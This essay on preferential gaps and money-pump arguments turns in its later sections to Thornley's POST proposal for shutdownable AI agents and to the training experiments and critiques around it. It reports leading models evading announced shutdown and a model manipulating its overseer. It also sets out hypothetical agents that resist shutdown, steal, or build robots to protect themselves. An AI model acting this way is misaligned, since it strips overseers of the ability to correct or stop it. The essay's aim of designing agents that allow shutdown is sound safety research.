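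One of the argument's several contested premises is that a gap that survives souring one option also survives some souring of the other. Gustafsson defends this by saying that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the two options compare, which should remain whichever one is slightly soured. An agent could perhaps have one-sided gaps, but the gaps in ordinary examples seem two-sided. If a ten-cent fare to a picnic doesn't settle the choice between the picnic and bowling, adding ten cents to the price of bowling shouldn't either.

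Wlodek Rabinowicz objects to line 2. If an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, each choice may be acceptable on one of them while the whole sequence is acceptable on neither. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the sequence gives you no guidance unless it rules out a choice at a particular moment. This seems right, but a critic can answer that the ban rules out taking A− at the last step. The dispute is then about line 3.

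Gustafsson once thought that giving up A is irrational if you go on to take A− but permissible if you take B, which conflicts with line 5. He now finds it implausible that later events could settle whether an earlier choice was rational. The resulting rule of precaution still seems excessive if you are certain you will take B, because you would be giving up a harmless option to guard against a mistake you know you won't make. Gustafsson answers that the derivation assumes nothing about what you expect to do. If the objection is that you must follow your own tie-breaking rule when the time comes, it is again an objection to line 3.

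Line 3 rests on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still available. Gustafsson compares looking back at A to worrying about a sunk cost. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* challenges the principle for ignoring what an agent can remember. In an online exchange about a rule that relies on past choices, Gustafsson replied that you can remember A and still have no reason to reject A−, because neither of the remaining options is better than it.

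That reply is less damaging here than it would be for an agent with cyclic preferences, who can often escape a pump only by turning down something they prefer. You have no preference between B and A−, so you can follow a policy of taking B without turning down anything you prefer. Gustafsson may be right that rationality doesn't require the policy, but that doesn't mean an agent who has it will lose money.

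*There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. It also stresses that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, need substantive assumptions that may be false. An AI system that reliably took B would escape the pump whether or not anyone could find a reason for its choice. Adam Bales argued in 2023 that we cannot infer merely from the fact that advanced AI will avoid exploitation that it will act as if it maximises expected utility.

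### Three rules for avoiding the loss

A good rule should also stop an agent from missing sure gains. In the single-sweetening pump, you can keep A, or give it up for a choice between B and A+. If you keep A, you miss out on A+, which you prefer to A and could certainly have had.

The AI researcher John Wentworth interprets a preferential gap as a refusal to trade in either direction, so that you give up what you have only for something you prefer. Peterson mentions a similar proposal by Nicolas Espinoza, a "status quo bias" under which you should swap only for something better or equal in value. If you apply this rule one trade at a time, you never give up A, which keeps you safe in the souring pump but makes you miss A+ in the sweetening pump.

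The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests a rule that you should never choose an option worse than one you turned down earlier. You may give up A for B, but you may not then take A−. Read literally, though, the rule lets you keep A in the sweetening pump, because you have not yet turned down A+ when you make that choice. Following the rule also takes some foresight, because if you gave up A and then found that only A− and A−− were left, you could not obey it.

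Sami Petersen combines looking back with planning ahead. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on one by Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, you eliminate every option that is worse than another, and then any option that you regard as exactly equal to one you have eliminated. Petersen's rule permits a plan at a given point if and only if:

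- the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
- no other plan that passes this test was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

In the souring pump, both B and A− pass the first test once you have given up A. But of the two, only B was acceptable at the start, because A was available and better than A−, so the rule requires you to take B. In the sweetening pump, keeping A fails the first test straight away.

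| Rule | Possible results of the souring pump | Possible results of the sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality, one choice at a time | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Trade only for what you prefer | A | A |
| Never choose worse than what you turned down | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or A+ |

The rule also blocks the Precaution Money Pump. At the start, only plans that end in A or B are acceptable, so you refuse A− and A−−. If you later also refuse B, you must keep A instead of taking B−. You never have to choose against your preferences, because the second condition only decides between options you do not rank.

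Petersen proves that an agent following this rule under certainty can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others. Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences are "Suzumura consistent", meaning that if a chain of options, each at least as good as the next, leads back to the first option, none of them is strictly better than the next. This condition is weaker than transitivity, and Bradley shows that it is exactly the condition under which Strong Maximality always permits at least one option.

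A similar result holds when chance events occur along the way. A plan that is acceptable at the start stays acceptable as long as the agent can still follow it, and no unacceptable plan becomes acceptable later. This assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed, that it values a plan by averaging over the ways the chance events could turn out, and that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen can drop the last assumption if the agent reasons backwards from its final choices.

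These proofs do not contradict Gustafsson's argument, because the second condition violates Decision-Tree Separability. They show what an agent can achieve if it may take its earlier choices into account. But the version for uncertain choices is of limited use to Bales and colleagues. In Petersen's model, an agent prefers one plan to another if every utility function that fits its preferences gives that plan a higher expected value. Such an agent must take the right box in Hare's case, whereas Competitiveness permits either. Someone who accepts Competitiveness can use the result for choices under certainty, but would need another way to compare uncertain plans.

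### Would a capable agent fill its own gaps?

Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a capable agent will not keep its preferential gaps for long. They picture the agent as a committee. Each member has complete preferences, and the agent prefers one option to another only if the members agree. The members can then all gain by making deals.

For example, suppose you will face one of two equally likely situations. In the first, you hold A and can swap it for B+. In the second, you hold B and can swap it for A+. You have no preference between the options in either situation.

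| Policy | You hold A and can get B+ | You hold B and can get A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | B+ | A+ |
| Refuse | A | B |

This case has the same structure as Two Opaque Boxes, with policies in place of boxes. Swapping has the higher expected utility for every member of the committee, just as the right box did on every completion, so they all want the agent to commit to swapping. Once it does, it behaves as if it preferred B+ to A and A+ to B, and further deals could fill more of the gaps in its preferences.

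As with the boxes, prospectism and stochastic dominance require the agent to make the deal, while Competitiveness lets it refuse. Whether an agent has any reason to complete its preferences in this way therefore depends partly on how the dispute over Hare's dollar is resolved.

A related worry, known as trammelling, is that an agent's past choices will restrict its later ones until the gaps disappear from its behaviour. The backward-looking rules might seem to lead to this. Suppose you choose B over A, and a trader unexpectedly offers you A− for B. You have a gap between B and A−, but you refuse every time because of your earlier choice.

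Petersen answers that when an agent knows all the choices ahead, following a plan does not create a new preference. If a hungry and thirsty mule sets off towards a bale of hay instead of a bucket of water, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. We also cannot describe such an agent as indifferent between A+ and B, because it might still take A+ when B+ is also available.

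Wentworth objects that this moves the trammelling to the start. If the agent settles on a plan immediately and then acts as if its preferences were complete, it matters little that it could have settled on a different plan. The example of the two swaps supports this objection, because in Petersen's model an agent that foresees both situations must adopt the policy of swapping, so it will reliably give up A for B+ despite the preferential gap between them.

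For agents that do not foresee all their choices, Petersen proves a limit on trammelling. No trammelling occurs if new choices bring no new outcomes. If they do bring new outcomes, suppose all the outcomes can be sorted into groups, where the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same group but none in different groups. The rule then always leaves the choice open between at least as many outcomes as there are groups. This result assumes transitive preferences and no chance events. With one group of A outcomes and one of B outcomes, it guarantees only that the choice between the best A and the best B stays open. It also concerns only what the rule permits, so an agent that habitually took the best B would obey the rule while behaving exactly as if it preferred B.

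## AI agents designed with preferential gaps

Bales and colleagues treat preferential gaps as something people happen to have, but Elliott Thornley wants to design AI agents with them so that the agents will not resist shutdown.

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. These demands conflict because most goals are easier for an agent to achieve if it keeps running, so a competent agent has a motive to stop people from pressing the button.

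### Why Thornley gives up completeness

A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, ending at shutdown. Suppose an agent exists to make money and prefers a long trajectory in which it makes $2 to an equally long one in which it makes $1. Let S be any shorter trajectory.

1. If the agent's preferences are complete, it can lack a preference between two trajectories only by being indifferent between them.
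2. If it is indifferent between S and the long $1 trajectory, it prefers the long $2 trajectory to S.
3. If it is indifferent between S and the long $2 trajectory, it prefers S to the long $1 trajectory.
4. So it has a preference between S and at least one of the long trajectories.

A useful agent ranks many long trajectories, and S can tie with at most one level in that ranking. When the agent prefers the longer trajectory, it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown. When it prefers the shorter one, it has a reason to cause shutdown, perhaps by misbehaving. Thornley therefore needs a lack of preference that survives sweetening, which a preferential gap provides.

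Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

These gaps are wider than the ones in Bales and colleagues' examples. If you are torn between bowling and a picnic, you would still be torn if one of them required a ten-cent tram fare, but not if the fare were a thousand dollars. An agent with POST would not prefer a longer trajectory to a shorter one, however much the longer one was improved.

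Thornley also uses "preference" differently. In this usage, an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This is a version of revealed preference that allows gaps, because random choice counts as a lack of preference. The 2025 paper cites Bader, Lederman and later work by Bales, but not the 2014 paper by Bales, Cohen and Handfield. Both papers concern what an agent with gaps should do when it is uncertain about outcomes.

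### From trajectories to gambles

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between different lengths need not resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent will never face a choice between lengths that are certain. Whatever it does, it will give every possible length some probability. An agent that gave a length zero probability would bet everything it had against that length, and no evidence could change its mind. Resisting shutdown only makes some lengths more likely than others.

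POST thus has to tell us something about gambles, and Thornley gets there in stages.

1. Two gambles that share no lengths contain no pair of outcomes that the agent ranks. By Negative Dominance, the agent has no preference between the gambles either.
2. If two gambles share some lengths but not others, Negative Dominance does not settle the matter. Thornley adds two conditions, Acyclicity (preferences do not run in a circle) and Non-Arbitrariness, to conclude that the agent has preferences only between gambles that cover exactly the same lengths.
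3. An agent that lacks a preference between several options will not pay to shift probability from one to another. If an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to pick your flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the server to bias the wheel.
4. Any gamble is a mixture of smaller gambles, one for each length. By stage 2 the agent has no preference between these parts, so by stage 3 it will not pay to shift probability between them.

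Thornley calls the result Neutrality. It applies when two gambles cover the same lengths. If the agent prefers the first gamble given some length, and finds it at least as good given every length, it reliably chooses the first, no matter how likely each length is. The 2024 proposal rested on a similar principle, which Thornley called Timestep Dominance.

Neutrality keeps an agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting uses resources the agent could otherwise put towards its goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because resisting takes time, energy and computing power. But an agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button simply because that is the best site. Thornley would guard against this by having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

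Neutrality also leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or forgo it and earn $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better given early shutdown and the second given late shutdown. With further assumptions, including transitivity and a weak form of Independence, Thornley derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises

Σ u(gamble given length l), added up over all the lengths l.

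If utility is money, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It behaves like someone certain that their actions don't affect when they will die.

### The paperclip case

Thornley's test case is an agent whose training has gone wrong, so that it cares only about making paperclips. It knows that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip but makes late shutdown much more likely.

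| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 clip (probability 0.9) | 3 clips (probability 0.1) |
| Resist | 0 clips (probability 0.1) | 2 clips (probability 0.9) |

Allow yields 1.2 clips on average and Resist yields 1.8, so an agent that maximised expected clips would resist. But under Neutrality the agent must allow shutdown, because Allow yields one more clip than Resist whether shutdown comes early or late.

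This resembles the fatalist's reasoning about the air-raid shelter. Trajectory length depends on what the agent does, so lengths are not states in Bales and colleagues' sense. Thornley replies with a case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character offers to protect your car for $10. Whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, you would rather not have paid. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield less likely, and you prefer paying $10 and having an intact windshield to paying nothing and having a smashed one. The paperclip agent has no corresponding preference for two clips and late shutdown over one clip and early shutdown, so it gains nothing by making late shutdown more likely.

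The rules in the dispute over Hare's boxes give different verdicts here. Neither Thornley nor Bales and colleagues compare these verdicts, but the difference follows from how the rules are defined.

Prospectism, applied to the agent's preferences over trajectories, permits either action. One coherent completion ranks every trajectory by its number of clips, which gives Resist the higher expected utility, 1.8 to 1.2. Another adds 10 to the utility of every trajectory with early shutdown, which gives Allow the higher expected utility, 10.2 to 2.8. Neither action stochastically dominates the other, because Allow is more likely to yield something at least as good as one clip with early shutdown, and Resist is more likely to yield something at least as good as two clips with late shutdown.

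For Competitiveness we need genuine states, and Thornley's probabilities do not determine how the outcomes line up. Suppose first that resisting can delay shutdown but never hasten it:

| | Early either way (0.1) | Resisting delays shutdown (0.8) | Late either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 clip, early | 1 clip, early | 3 clips, late |
| Resist | 0 clips, early | 2 clips, late | 2 clips, late |

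In the middle column, the agent has a preferential gap. In the outer columns, the lengths are the same and the agent prefers the result of Allow. Only Allow is competitive, so Strong Competitiveness requires the agent to choose it.

Now suppose in one case out of ten, the overseers plan to leave the agent running but would shut it down at once if they caught it resisting. In the other nine, they plan to shut it down early, and resistance would stop them.

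| | Resisting delays shutdown (0.9) | Resisting hastens shutdown (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 clip, early | 3 clips, late |
| Resist | 2 clips, late | 0 clips, early |

Each outcome has the same probability as before, but the agent now has a gap in both states. Both actions are competitive, so Competitiveness permits the agent to resist.

This second table has the same structure as the die version of the opaque boxes, with a paperclip instead of Hare's dollar. Neutrality gives the same answer in both tables because it ignores states. Strong Competitiveness requires Allow if there is any chance at all that the lengths coincide, and it would be rash to make an agent's safety depend on whether there is such a chance.

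### What competence guarantees

Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy most of these conditions by default, so designers mainly need to train in POST. If Competitiveness is true, rationality alone does not guarantee that agents will satisfy the conditions, and an agent with POST could resist shutdown in the second table without making any mistake.

A defender of Competitiveness has to reject Thornley's condition, which says that rationality forbids accepting worse outcomes to shift probability between options one does not rank. In Hare's original case, you have no preference between A+ and B+, you prefer A+ to A, and you prefer B+ to B, so the condition implies that you must take the right box. It also requires the right box in the die version, where both prospectism and stochastic dominance permit either box. Thornley's condition is therefore more demanding than Hare's side of the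 dispute needed.

Thornley offers two further reasons to expect it of competent agents. First, it would be odd to let the wheel pick your ice cream on Monday, when you could have chosen a flavour yourself, and then bribe the server to bias the wheel on Tuesday. Second, training will discourage such bribes. A coffee-fetching agent that pays the barista to raise its chance of getting the right-hand cup instead of an identical one on the left wastes the user's money, so the user will penalise it.

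The coffee example shows only that training discourages paying when the user is indifferent. Orthodox theorists already agree that one shouldn't pay to swap equally good things. The disputed cases involve preferential gaps, where paying the bribe may give you a better chance of something that is worth more on one way of completing your preferences. Negative Dominance is disputed too. Francis and Gustafsson reject it because of their job-offer example.

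A designer can still require more of an agent than rationality does. Competitiveness permits the agent to resist shutdown in the second table, but an agent that always allowed shutdown would not violate Competitiveness either. Thornley takes this attitude to money pumps, arguing that it hardly matters whether resolute choice is rational as long as we can train agents to practise it. The same attitude towards Neutrality seems right, but it means that designers must train agents to satisfy Neutrality and test whether they do.

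### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way of training agents to satisfy POST. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins. In the main example, the run ended after four timesteps unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The best coin the agent could reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

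The agent played the same grid many times in a row, with no memory of earlier runs. For collecting a coin of value c it received

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current run, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has played two short runs has its next reward multiplied by 0.9 if it plays another short one, and by about 1.11 if it plays a long one.

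Agents get more reward for varying the length, but an agent without memory cannot alternate between lengths. Its best option is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected reward does this. They trained agents for 131,072 runs, and the agents learned to vary the length and collect the right coins. This took only slightly longer than teaching ordinary agents to collect coins.

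Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 grids using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of such choices and tested it on 1,000 others.

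Usefulness in these tests is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always picks the same length and 1 if it picks two lengths equally often.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
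| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one length about 78% of the time and the other 22%, so the networks were still some way from an even split. The language model came closer, taking the best long option 436 times and the best short one 564 times in one set of 1,000 tests. The ordinarily trained model took the long one every time. The new reward also made the networks more useful on unfamiliar grids, which Cullen and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that choosing at random keeps the networks from memorising the training grids.

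Another test is closer to the shutdown problem. The language model could influence a human overseer, which brought a higher expected reward but weakened oversight, or leave the overseer alone, which brought a higher reward for a given trajectory length. Across 100 prompts, the ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the model with the new training did so 47% of the time.

That is a large drop, but an agent with Neutrality would have left the overseer alone every time. We would expect a rate of 47% if the model had learned to toss a coin whenever length was at stake, and Thornley says competent agents will not carry that behaviour over to resisting shutdown. The model is small, and a more capable one might do better. For now, the step from POST to Neutrality rests on the philosophical argument. Cullen and colleagues leave testing it in uncertain environments to future work.

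### The price in performance

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that POST makes agents much less useful. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two timesteps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins on the grid. An agent with POST presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a million coins, so the loss can grow without limit. The agent still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad likens the agent's reasoning to that of someone who refuses to pay taxes because, jailed or not, they would be better off with the money.

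Thornley defends the agent's coherence in the reply about the windshield, but Thorstad's complaint is about the user, who may well prefer the longer run. Part of the user's loss disappears outside the training grids. An agent with Neutrality+ invests for the future. It also protects itself from accidents, since only a shutdown signal ends a trajectory, so a rubbish-collecting robot would wait for a gap in the traffic. But the agent still will not give up anything to stay switched on, even for its user's benefit. That limitation is hard to separate from the safety that Thornley wants, though users can often extend the run themselves.

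Whether POST is worth its drawbacks depends on how agents would behave without it. Thorstad points out that a dog who wants to eat something disgusting may still drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent that would rather keep running may prefer to stop once people ask it to, especially if it takes the request as a warning of disaster. The evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad discusses, three of thirteen leading models evaded an announced shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

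Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, would give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task. They want incomplete preferences for a different reason, so that an AI system can learn from people who cannot rank two options. Their design would avoid the drawback Thorstad describes whenever nobody has asked the agent to stop. But the agent must then recognise what counts as evading an instruction. Thornley thinks that is hard to train because it depends on complicated human preferences, whereas the length of a trajectory is easy to measure.

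### Recklessness and advance planning

An agent that ignores the probability of shutdown will also ignore it when shutdown would be bad for the user. In Thornley's Work or Steal case, an agent tries to increase its user's bank balance. Working earns $1 with a 1% chance of early shutdown, while stealing earns $2 with a 99% chance. If the agent avoids early shutdown, it earns another $100 whichever option it chose.

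| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | $3 |

Stealing is a dollar better given either length, so the agent steals. This is the paperclip case again, except that Neutrality now requires the harmful action.

Thornley replies that the agent will at least let us shut it down, and that we can then retrain it to care about the law. If stealing at the first timestep were worth 0 to the agent instead of 2, it would choose to work rather than steal. This answer is reasonable for thefts that somebody notices, but less reassuring when the first reckless act does irreversible damage.

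An agent might also arrange in advance for something else to resist shutdown on its behalf. Suppose it has $2 and a coin toss will decide its prospects. If the coin lands heads, it will earn nothing more and shut down late. If the coin lands tails, it will probably shut down early, but would earn another $3 if it survived. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will protect it if the coin lands tails.

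| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown, no further earnings | Late shutdown, $3 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Given early shutdown, the agent has $2 with or without the robot. Given late shutdown, it has $2.50 on average without the robot and about $3.33 with it. Neutrality therefore requires it to build a free robot, which is a way of resisting shutdown.

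Thornley answers that robots cost money. If this one costs $1, the agent's total under Neutrality+ is 4.5 without it and about 3.3 with it, so the agent doesn't build it. With the same figures, however, it would build any robot that cost less than about 42 cents. Thornley adds that an agent indifferent to early shutdown would build the robot in the cheapest way, probably in plain view. Building it openly makes the plan easier to stop, but overseers must be watching before the toss.

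### Trammelling and shutdown

An agent with POST might come to favour long trajectories after all if its past choices gradually close its preferential gaps, a process called trammelling. Thornley replies that the agent would still disprefer resistance, because trammelling affects choices between options that the agent does not rank, and under Neutrality it already ranks allowing shutdown above any costly resistance. Neutrality+ also makes the agent's preferences complete over gambles that cover the same trajectory lengths, and Thornley holds that the agent will face only such gambles in use.

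The reply works for an agent that has Neutrality. But suppose training produces only POST, and the agent compares gambles as Wentworth and Lorell's committee does, preferring one only if every member agrees. In the paperclip case, a member who counts only clips votes to resist, and a member who strongly favours early shutdown votes to allow it. The agent then has a gap between Allow and Resist, and a plan or a deal between the members could lead the agent to resist.
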